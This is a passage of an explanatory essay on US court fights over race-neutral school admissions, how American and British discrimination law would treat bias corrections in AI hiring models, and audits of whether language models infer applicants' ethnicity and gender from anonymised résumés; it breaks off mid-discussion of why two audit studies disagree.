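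For one admissions cycle during the pandemic, Boston filled its three selective "exam schools" using grades, postcodes and family income instead of test scores, as Justia's *Boston Parent Coalition for Acad. Excellence Corp. v. The School Committee* (2023) summarises. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, declined to block the plan. Education Week (2021) quotes the court's view that it is probably legal for schools to prefer neutral criteria that "cause underrepresented races to be less underrepresented". In its final ruling in December 2023, the court found nothing unconstitutional in having racial diversity as a goal of a facially neutral plan, as Vaznis reports in *Appeals court upholds legality of Boston’s temporary exam school admission policy*.

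The evidence of discriminatory purpose was stronger than in Virginia. Barley and colleagues recount that the chair of the school committee mocked Asian names at a public hearing, and two other members wrote of almost laughing out loud. The district judge found that three of the seven members had some racial animus, and that the committee had chosen the plan precisely because of its racial effects. The First Circuit still ruled against the parents. It saw no relevant effect because White and Asian students still held more than their share of places.

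The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected both times. In the Virginia case, he wrote that the Fourth Circuit had in effect permitted deliberate racial discrimination as long as it was "not too severe".

### Philadelphia's postcodes as a possible proxy for race

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, sided with Alito in February 2026. Philadelphia had changed how it admitted students to its four most competitive high schools. It ended interviews and recommendation letters, kept standardised tests suspended and introduced an essay graded by computer. It also selected six postcodes and admitted every qualified student living there to whichever of the four schools they applied to. Qualified students from elsewhere entered a lottery for the remaining places.

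Black and Hispanic residents together made up 64.7% to 95.1% of the population in five of the six postcodes. In the sixth, white residents were the largest group, at 44.7%. Asian residents made up 1.15% to 5.7% of each postcode, compared with 10% of the whole school district.

A district judge dismissed the parents' case before trial. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), he reasoned that the school district had treated all qualified students within the six zip codes alike, regardless of race, and all those outside them alike too. Judge Hardiman (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, answered that this is true of any neutral rule that officials apply evenly. Such treatment shows that the rule is neutral in form, which nobody disputed.

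The evidence about the school district's purpose was mixed. The official whose office chose the postcodes swore that it had picked the ones that sent the fewest students to the four schools, and had not considered race. A 2017 report had already identified some areas as under-represented. But three weeks after the death of George Floyd in 2020, the district had promised to examine its work "through the lens of racial equity". It then set a target of raising the Black and Hispanic share of eighth-graders qualified for selective schools from 33.8% to at least 52%, which it called progress towards matching the population. When it announced the new admissions policy, it linked the changes to its commitment to antiracism. Its head of equity later testified that race was always part of the conversation.

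Hardiman's main criticism was that the district judge had looked at how the school district carried out the policy but paid too little attention to why it had wanted one. An analyst can choose postcodes without looking at racial statistics and still serve a racial purpose set by someone else. Hardiman relied on both the postcodes' racial make-up and officials' statements about their aims, rather than inferring a proxy from correlation alone.

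As for the policy's effect, offers to white students had fallen at all four schools and offers to Asian students at three. The school district replied that each group's share of offers closely matched its share of qualified applicants. At Palumbo, for example, Asian students were 38% of qualified applicants and 39% of those admitted. Hardiman was not persuaded, because the policy had also changed what "qualified" meant. Between 2021 and 2022, the Black share of Palumbo's qualified applicants rose from 11% to 24%, while the Asian share fell from 38% to 28%. The pattern was weaker at Masterman, another of the four schools, where the Asian share rose from 37% to 39%.

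The court held that a reasonable jury or judge could find both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect, and sent the case back for trial. It did not itself find that Philadelphia had discriminated, and it expressed no opinion on whether the policy would survive strict scrutiny. The school district has since dropped the computer-graded essay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reports that the lead plaintiff's daughter is Black. Chalkbeat's *Appeals court* (2026) reports that the district still gives priority to certain postcodes, though it has changed some of them.

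### How the courts measure effect

The appeals courts use different comparisons, and the figures from Thomas Jefferson show how much this matters:

| Appeals court | What the challenger has to show | Asian American applicants to Thomas Jefferson |
|---|---|---|
| First and Fourth Circuits | The group does worse than its share of the applicants or population | No effect: 48.59% of applicants, 54.36% of offers |
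| Third Circuit | A real loss, which a significant fall from the old policy to the new one can help to prove | Probable effect: 65–75% of offers before, 54.36% after |
| Second Circuit | Harm to an individual from a racially motivated rule, even if the group as a whole loses nothing | An effect if one applicant can show such harm |
| Seventh and Eighth Circuits | No separate effect, which matters only as evidence of purpose | Nothing further to show |

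The Second Circuit's rule comes from a 2024 case about New York City's selective high schools. As Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026) recount in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the city expanded a special admissions route for low-income students, allegedly to exclude Asian Americans, but the number of Asian Americans admitted rose in some years. The court let the case proceed because the expansion could still have harmed particular students.

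The Fourth Circuit's measure has a weakness already seen with the résumé scorer. If one group has unusually strong applicants, a fair process will admit its members at an above-average rate. Officials who wanted fewer of them could lower that rate towards the average and still pass the test.

Mills gives the example of Harvard in the 1920s, whose leaders were alarmed by the number of Jewish students and moved away from test scores towards judgements of "character". The Jewish share of the first-year class fell from 28% in 1925 to below 15%. Jews were under 4% of the American population at the time, so by a population benchmark Harvard had done them no harm. The example is a much stronger objection to a 2026 ruling by a federal judge in Boston than to the Fourth Circuit's approach, which compares a group with the applicants and not with the population. According to Roper and colleagues, the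 Boston judge read the First Circuit's decision as requiring that a group fall below its share of the city's school-age children. An appeal is pending.

Comparing offers before and after a change also has problems. The Fourth Circuit feared that the comparison would turn the old racial mix into an "immutable quota", so that schools could never safely change their rules. Rushing and Hardiman reply that a challenger must also prove a racial purpose, and Hardiman adds that a trivial change may not count. Their reply answers the fear of a quota fairly well, but the comparison still treats the old rule as the baseline, even if that rule was unfair. Philadelphia's old system, for example, sometimes admitted unqualified students through personal connections. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, discusses this problem in *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for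 Fair Admissions* (2024).

### The case now before the Supreme Court

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle-school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. Under the challenged rule, the county screens all its fifth-graders using grades, reading levels and test scores, then holds a lottery among those who qualify, without considering race at either stage.

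The dispute is about how the county ranks test scores. It compares each pupil only with pupils from schools with similar levels of poverty, and a pupil must reach the 85th percentile of that group. According to data that the parents obtained after losing in the district court, pupils in the lowest-poverty schools needed a maths score at the 93rd percentile of the whole county to enter the lottery for the science programmes, while those in the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the low-poverty schools.

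The parents first sued over an earlier policy, which the county had used from 2017. During those years, the Asian American share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. In 2020 the pandemic made an in-person exam impractical, and the county switched to the lottery for pupils entering in 2021. The district judge still let the case over the earlier policy proceed in September 2021, because she thought a racial motive was plausible. That month the county announced that it would keep the lottery, and in December the parents amended their complaint to challenge it instead. The judge dismissed the amended case because she found no plausible racial motive behind the lottery and no disparate impact, since Asian Americans still won places at a higher rate than other applicants. In the lottery's first year, their share of places fell at two of the four schools and rose at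 the other two. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on February 3, 2026, the day after the Philadelphia ruling.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) concerns only whether someone who challenges a facially neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must establish that the targeted group suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents had asked more broadly whether they had to show any disparate impact before a court could look at evidence of intent. The Court could therefore reject the Fourth Circuit's benchmark and still require some other proof of effect. The question before the Court also excludes whether a school may lawfully aim for a more diverse class.

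A win for the parents would revive their case without deciding it, because they would still have to show a racial purpose. Barley and colleagues, who represent the county, gave this reason when they urged the Court not to take the case, and they called the plan a "colorblind lottery". The parents' opening brief is due on December 10, 2026 and the county's on January 19, 2027. The Court will hear the case during its current term (Modan, 2026, *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*).

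### Whether a school may aim for a racial mix

The deeper disagreement is about purpose. Hardiman reasons that a school has acted "because of" an effect on racial groups if it adopts a postcode preference to get more Black and Hispanic students. He also reasons that, with a fixed number of places, more for some groups means fewer for others. The Fourth Circuit distinguished wanting to include some groups from wanting to exclude another.

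Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends the school in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024). In a passage that Mills quotes to attack, she argues that a university may deliberately choose neutral policies to "increase the enrollment of minority students", because such policies "do not involve race-based differential treatment". A white student in a preferred postcode gets the preference, and a Black student outside it does not, as happened to the lead plaintiff's daughter in Philadelphia.

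In *The Magnet-School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024), Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warns that a ban on such aims would threaten many policies outside schools, since governments often adopt race-neutral measures partly to narrow racial gaps.

Students for Fair Admissions says that neutral wording makes no difference if the purpose is racial. Mills argues that a government violates the Constitution whenever it intentionally uses a proxy to discriminate by race, and accuses schools of searching for proxies since the day *SFFA* came out. The brief also quotes Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *SFFA* but said at oral argument that one can offend the Constitution "by devising a proxy mechanism" to reach the results of a forbidden classification. The principle therefore has support on both sides of the Court. Its application to diversity plans is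 less certain, because precedents such as the Alabama voting case involved officials who wanted to keep a group out. Mills relies on the Court's statement in *SFFA* that eliminating racial discrimination "means eliminating all of it", and so sees no exception for well-meant discrimination. Hellman would reply that *SFFA* condemned treating individuals differently by race, which a neutral rule doesn't do, whatever the motive behind it.

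The federal government supported the school board in the Thomas Jefferson case but has since changed sides. On July 29, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memo that warns recipients of federal money against "unlawful proxies". It treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if an organisation selects it because it correlates with race or sex, or uses it with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people on those grounds. Its examples include asking job applicants about "lived experience" in ways that really assess their racial background, and recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial composition. The memo does not bind courts, and it calls its recommended practices non-binding suggestions. On the memo's wording, a school would be using an unlawful proxy if it picked postcodes for their racial make-up, but not if it picked them only because few of their students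 had enrolled.

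## How discrimination law applies to the training of a model

American discrimination law mostly regulates decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The company that trains a model usually doesn't make those decisions, so how the law treats a training method depends on who uses the finished model and for what. A trained model also has no written rule that a judge could read the way they can read a school's admissions policy.

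### Whom each law binds

The Constitution and Title VI, which govern the school cases, bind only governments and recipients of federal money, so they cover a city that scores job applicants but not a private shop without federal funding. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act binds public and private employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. Other federal statutes cover housing and credit.

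Title VII forbids an employer to reject someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer does not reject anyone by training a language model, so the law mostly affects developers through their customers. An employer that rejects an applicant based on a model's score is legally responsible for that decision, and has good reason to ask the vendor how it trained the model.

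The lawsuit against Workday tests a more direct way to hold a developer liable. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and in 2024 the judge let the applicants argue that Workday acted as its customers' agent when its software screened people out. That theory fits a company that sells hiring software much better than one that sells a general-purpose model, which customers may use to score résumés or for tasks unrelated to hiring.

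### Ricci and the ban on adjusting scores

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did best, and the results would have led to no promotions for Black firefighters. The city threw the results out because it feared a lawsuit over the exam's unequal effect. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the race of those who passed. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable.

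An employer that runs a scoring model and discards the shortlist after seeing its racial make-up would be in much the same position as New Haven. Scholars disagree about whether *Ricci* also covers an employer that changes the model before using it. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) cites the case as a sign that fear of a disparate impact may not justify revising a selection method. Law professor Pauline Kim thinks *Ricci* will rarely apply. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, she points out that New Haven had announced its exam in advance and that candidates had spent time and money studying for it. Applicants don't study for a model that reads old résumés, so an employer that changes it for future applicants doesn't upset settled expectations.

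In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore can't use separate cut-offs to equalise selection rates on these tests, even though Lipton and colleagues proved that no other method of equalising them is more accurate.

The ban may not cover every model. Kim notes that a score calculated from work history, rather than from an applicant's answers to set tasks, might not count as an employment test. Kim still expects courts to be hostile to racial cut-offs, since they resemble quotas. Ho and Xiang conclude that separate cut-offs by race in lending would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

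### Whether correcting a model for bias is itself discrimination

Most methods of reducing bias are less blunt than separate cut-offs, but Ho and Xiang argue that courts would probably treat any that use race as "algorithmic affirmative action" and apply strict scrutiny. They compare these methods to the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck down that system in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) and upheld the law school's more flexible system in *Grutter* the same day. Machine learning works by assigning numerical weights, so it looks more like the undergraduate system.

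Ho and Xiang also doubt the usual defences. Arguing that race is only one of a model's many inputs may not help a developer, because Michigan's undergraduate system had many inputs too. Using race only in training has the drawbacks that Lipton and colleagues described, which make it harder to show that the method is narrowly tailored, even though it looks more neutral.

The justification Ho and Xiang find most promising comes from cases about government contracts, in which the Court has allowed explicit racial remedies for a government's own past discrimination. Under this reasoning, a city with strong evidence that its own recruiters were biased could correct its hiring model for that bias, but not for the effects of unequal schools. Ho and Xiang wrote before *SFFA*, but this justification has survived it. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights case, the Court again accepted remedying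 "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" as a compelling interest. Proving how much of a model's gap comes from one employer's past conduct would still be very difficult.

Kim thinks a court should start this analysis by asking whether a race-aware method discriminates against anyone, before asking whether the method is justified. Governments collect racial data in the census, and employers advertise jobs where more minority applicants will see them, and neither practice needs special justification. On Kim's reading, classifying individuals by race to decide what they get is legally suspect, but being aware of race when designing a fair process is not generally a problem.

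Kim also argues that a rejected white applicant would struggle to prove harm, because there is no single model that the developer would have built if it had ignored race. Developers choose among many datasets, features and training procedures, and the results depend partly on chance. Kim cites an experiment in which removing one person from the training data changed the model's decision about somebody else. An applicant rejected by the corrected model might also have been rejected by many of the uncorrected models the developer could have built.

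This is a good answer to one applicant who claims to have lost a particular job, but it is less convincing if many applicants show that the correction lowered their group's chances overall. Kim replies that courts do not treat worse odds as discrimination when an employer recruits more widely. But wider recruitment adds competitors, whereas a corrected model changes how the same competitors rank.

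The federal government has since rejected much of Kim's position. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, treats even neutral actions as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter a racial balance. It cites Alito's dissent in the Thomas Jefferson case, which is not binding, and *Ames v. Ohio* (2025). In *Ames*, the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim. White or male applicants who object to a corrected model therefore face the same standard as anyone else.

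### Disparate impact in three steps

Removing identity from a model protects an employer much less against a claim of disparate impact, which needs no proof of intent. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

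1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Model C, the résumé scorer that never received names or pronouns, advanced 40% of the men and 15% of the women. Withholding that information is no defence at the first step, because federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Model C's rate for women is less than two-fifths of its rate for men. Model A would also fall below the threshold, at 24% against 40%, although it treated qualified men and women alike. Its developer would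 have to defend it at the second step by showing that everyone it advanced could do the job.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

The third step has attracted computer scientists because alternatives to a model are easy to produce. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, explain that many models can be equally accurate for the same task because the same number of errors can fall on different people. Suppose that two more models score the 100 men and 100 women from the earlier example, of whom 50 men and 30 women are qualified:

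| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Correct decisions | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 60, of whom 45 qualified | 20, of whom 15 qualified | 160 of 200 | 40 points |
| Model E | 48, of whom 40 qualified | 32, of whom 20 qualified | 160 of 200 | 16 points |

Both models advance 80 people and classify 80% of applicants correctly. Black and colleagues would call Model E a less discriminatory algorithm because it performs as well as the other model but has a smaller gap in selection rates. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model E and may never notice its smaller gap.

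Developers already try many combinations of data, features and settings to make their models more accurate. Black and colleagues suggest that developers also record the gap between demographic groups for each version, then choose the version with the smallest gap among those that perform about equally well. An independent monitor who examined the lender Upstart found models that had less disparate impact than the original and performed comparably. The monitor did not explore every stage of development.

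Black, Kim and colleagues want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model in hiring, housing or credit. Rejected applicants rarely have the data or computing resources to find an alternative. The legal history gives this proposal some support. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that a practice was not necessary if an acceptable alternative would do the job equally well with less racial impact, which made alternatives part of the employer's defence. In 1975 the Supreme Court described alternatives as a separate third step but did not expressly reject the earlier approach. In 1991 Congress did not define the step but restored the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before a Supreme Court decision that had favoured employers. Courts could therefore still read a duty to search into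 the second step, the employer's defence, though the usual view puts the burden on the plaintiff.

### How far a search can go

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) work out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible. In the example, a perfect model would advance 50 men and 30 women, a gap of 20 points. Each wrong decision changes one group's selection rate by one point, so closing the gap takes at least 20 wrong decisions, and a model with no gap can be at most 90% accurate on these applicants. Models D and E each make 40 mistakes, so a model could match their accuracy and have no gap, but a model that made only five mistakes could narrow the gap to 15 points at best. Even when a better model is mathematically possible, the résumés may not contain the information needed to build it.

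Finding the best alternative is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Laufer and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because a developer only needs a better model. When they generated alternative models at random on real datasets, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

The more serious problem Laufer and colleagues raise is that a plaintiff who builds an alternative model during a lawsuit may already have seen all the available data, whereas developers normally test a model on data they kept out of its training. They describe a useless rule that accepts everyone with a good outcome in the company's old records and everyone who applied later. It has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap between groups among the later applicants. Checking its accuracy on the later applicants would not help much, since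 a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. They conclude that judges cannot rely on accuracy and gap measurements alone and must ask whether an alternative is reasonable, giving some weight to how simple it is.

### Looking at group outcomes to reduce them

An employer can find Model E, which advances twelve fewer men than Model D, only by comparing outcomes for men and women, and it would choose Model E because of that comparison. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in *Ricci* that disparate-impact law often requires employers to evaluate racial outcomes and make decisions because of them. If the groups were racial, an employer that refused Model E might lose at the third step of a disparate-impact case, while one that adopted it might be sued for disparate treatment by members of the group that lost places. *Ricci* left open whether the Constitution permits a law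 that puts employers in this position.

Frank Fagan, of South Texas College of Law Houston, proposes a test of a model's inputs in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025). Of two equally accurate models, he would prefer the one with the weaker "total proxy power". Suppose a bank predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. If both features lose all their predictive power once a statistician adds marital status, they were only proxies for divorce. Under Fagan's test, the bank should replace them if it can find a feature unrelated to marital status that predicts default equally well.

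If the replacement reduces accuracy somewhat, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could eventually cap how much proxy power a model may have. Unlike Black and colleagues, Fagan would have plaintiffs search for alternatives, provided that they get access to testing data. The proposal suits a credit model with a short list of inputs. A language model that reads a whole résumé has no such list, so someone would first have to decide what counts as a feature. Measuring proxy power also requires records or estimates of people's groups, so the developer would still have to look at identity.

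### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate-impact claims. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the agency's only Democratic appointee objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

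On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. It read each step of the statute in the employer's favour, though it did not call for abolishing disparate impact. Under its reading, plaintiffs must first prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. At the second step, employers need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and blind auditions are presumed to be job-related. At the third, any alternative must be equally effective, including in cost. A résumé scorer with some ability to predict performance would probably pass the second step. The third would remain a risk, because Black and colleagues expect a search to find equally accurate models.

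Other agencies followed. The Transportation Department said the next day that it was rescinding its disparate-impact rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines.

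The Justice Department's opinion does not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress enacted in 1991. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

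In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states took the opposite side. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* maintains that disparate-impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. It also recommends collecting data to check that policies are fair. State officials are therefore urging a company that hires in New York to look at outcomes by group, while the Justice Department warns that disparate-impact liability pushes employers towards discrimination.

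Some rules address AI directly. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one. Federal purchasing rules define "unbiased" differently. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order mainly concerns what models tell their users, and a model could satisfy both principles and still produce a demographically skewed shortlist of job candidates.

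### How British law differs

British law puts less weight than US law on what a decision-maker intended. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that direct discrimination, the nearest British equivalent of disparate treatment, depends on whether a protected characteristic was the reason for less favourable treatment and does not require a hostile motive.

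In a 1990 case, a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the pension age itself differed by sex. British courts have also treated pregnancy as an exact proxy for sex. Deleting sex from a model's inputs therefore does not rule out direct discrimination if an exact proxy remains.

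Most proxies are not exact. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other listed a club, relying on it would fall under the rules on indirect discrimination, which cover neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Claimants do not have to prove why the practice disadvantages them.

British law does not generally forbid developers from knowing or considering a protected characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that using one in a model may avoid direct discrimination if it makes the model more accurate without treating anyone less favourably, but they found no British legal guidance on the point. Separate cut-offs for men and women would be much riskier, because a man who missed the men's cut-off but would have passed the women's has a clear complaint. The employer's good intentions would not be a defence.

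### The legal objection at each of the five places

In the United States, the objection to using identity depends on where it enters a model's development or use.

1. **The input at the time of use.** The objection is strongest here, especially if the model gives a group extra points or a lower cut-off. Kim would make an exception for a model that uses race only to interpret other facts, as in the example of talented students who choose engineering in one group and finance in another. No settled precedent protects such a model. Removing identity from the input largely avoids this objection, but not a disparate-impact claim.

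2. **Labels on training examples.** The objection varies with what the developer does with the labels. Kim sees little risk in collecting more examples from an underrepresented group, or in removing an irrelevant feature after discovering its racial effect. One screening model had linked job performance to being named Jared and playing lacrosse at high school. Kim is much less sure about software that keeps removing features until a gap disappears, and Ho and Xiang doubt that withholding race from the finished model would save such a method. When Kim wrote in 2022, no court had ruled on these techniques.

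3. **The design of the method.** The objection is fairly weak when the design makes a model ignore identity, for example by training it to give the same score to two résumés that differ only in the name. The developer has named race or sex as a category, but no applicant gains a preference. Kim also defends choosing a different outcome to predict. A widely used health-care model had predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for illness, and so gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white ones. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced the disparity. Courts have yet to settle how the law treats either kind of design.

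4. **Evaluation and choice between models.** Measuring outcomes by group carries little risk in itself. In 2000 a federal court rejected a challenge to the census's questions about race, distinguishing collecting such data from using it to classify people. Choosing a model because its racial gap is smaller is more exposed, for the reason Scalia gave. *Ricci* does not settle whether an employer may make that choice before it has scored any real applicants.

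5. **The developer's purpose.** A developer who picks proxies in order to exclude a group breaks the law even if the model never receives anyone's race. Whether a neutral change becomes unlawful because it aims to help a group is the question that divides judges in the school cases, and the Supreme Court's pending case will not decide it. Kim's advice is to have a reason beyond the numbers. A developer who deletes supervisors' ratings because they were inaccurate for Black employees has a much better defence than one who deletes whatever will bring the shortlist to a chosen racial mix, even if the two end up with the same model.

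## Audits of whether models infer identity from anonymised text

Removing names and pronouns from a résumé largely avoids the legal objection to using identity in a model's decisions. Whether it also removes bias depends on whether the model can still work out an applicant's race or sex and, if so, whether it then decides differently. Researchers study both questions with audits, most of which work like the swap test. Models can usually infer identity when the clues are clear, but the evidence that this changes their decisions is much more mixed.

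### Recovering identity from Singapore résumés

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on 4,100 invented résumés. They collected 100 real job advertisements from Singapore and had a model write one plain résumé for each. They made 40 more versions of every résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The added details suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and either a man or a woman. For example, one résumé for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building his own computers, while one for a Malay woman listed Malay, teaching traditional dance and performing at weddings. No résumé had a name, and the versions for each job were otherwise identical.

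When the researchers asked models to guess who the applicants were, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender on a measure called F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, which is the share of the résumés labelled Malay that really are Malay versions, with recall, which is the share of all the Malay versions that the model finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

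Suppose there are 120 Malay résumés, and a model labels 100 résumés as Malay, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.82. Tan and colleagues averaged F1 over the groups, so a model could not score well by always guessing the same group.

To find out which clues mattered, they removed hobbies first, then volunteering, then activities and finally languages. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produced these scores:

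| Clues left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Identifying gender depended on several weaker clues that added up, as Bayes' rule would predict. But because the researchers always removed languages last, they never tested whether the other clues would reveal ethnicity by themselves.

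The test also made guessing easy. The prompt told models to make their best guess from stereotypes, and gave an example in which rugby, Italian and Spanish pointed to a Caucasian man. The high scores show that models can infer identity from these clues when asked, but a model screening applicants might never make the guess.

### What the models decided in Singapore

Tan and colleagues also had the 18 models act as hiring managers. In one test, a model compared a résumé containing clues with the plain résumé for the same job, and could choose either or declare a tie. The résumé with clues scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so it would average 0.5 if the model ignored the clues. Résumés for all four ethnicities averaged between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the type of job. Models apparently preferred a résumé with the extra section, whatever it suggested about the applicant. The gap between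 the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points.

In the other test, models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. All 41 résumés for a job should have tied, but on average a group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 points.

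Chinese men most often ranked first, while Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. The order was moderately to strongly consistent across models, and such consistency would be very unlikely if the gaps were noise. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce the gaps.

However, some of the clues may be relevant to the job, as a robotics club could suggest technical skill. Fifteen of the 18 models ranked Chinese men first for jobs held by roughly equal numbers of men and women, but only four did so for jobs held mostly by women. Tan and colleagues answer that Chinese résumés did best on average in every type of job. In a follow-up, they also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often in all four, although the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points across the models.

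The follow-up rules out the robotics club as the whole explanation, but job relevance remains a possible one, because Mandarin may be useful to an employer in a country where 74% of people are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

### Sydney résumés that list only English

Chen and Xiao (2026) tested the clues that the Singapore study had not. For *Beyond the Name*, they wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Only the descriptions of community work, activities and interests suggested whether an applicant was Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations. They used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, and let each model answer that it could not tell.

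On average, the models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right with the most explicit clues. With the faintest clues, success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, while guessing at random among the five groups would be right 20% of the time. Models can therefore still infer the group from a résumé after the languages line is deleted, but how often they succeed depends heavily on how obvious the other clues are.

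Chen and Xiao then asked the models to choose between résumés. When they forbade ties, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. One comparison with Anglo résumés produced a selection ratio of 0.39, meaning one group's selection rate was 39% of the other's. Under American regulators' four-fifths guideline, a ratio that low would count as strong evidence of adverse impact. But when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

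A forced choice can create such a gap because a model that rates two applicants equally must still pick one, and a slight tendency may then decide every case. If a model picked the applicant from one group in 28 of 100 pairs and the applicant from the other group in 72, the ratio would be 0.39 (28/72), even if it rated the applicants in every pair as equally qualified.

When the models instead scored résumés one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also recommended every applicant for the shortlist. Although these models could often infer an applicant's identity, Chen and Xiao could not detect an effect on the models' decisions.

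### Why the two studies disagree about decisions

The forced-choice artefact does not explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues' prompt allowed ties. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies compared scores. Suppose one group's résumé scores one point higher than another's for one job in ten, and they tie for the other nine. The average difference is 0.1 points, which is below the limit that Chen and Xiao found. But the first group has the top score, alone or tied, for all ten jobs and the second for only nine, a gap of 10 percentage points. Both studies could therefore be describing models that treat applicants almost identically. Whether that small difference matters depends on whether an employer shortlists only the top scorers.

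The measure cannot be the whole explanation, though. Chen and Xiao also counted top scores, and found that the order of the groups changed unpredictably from one model to another, whereas in Singapore it was fairly stable. Three differences in design may account for this:

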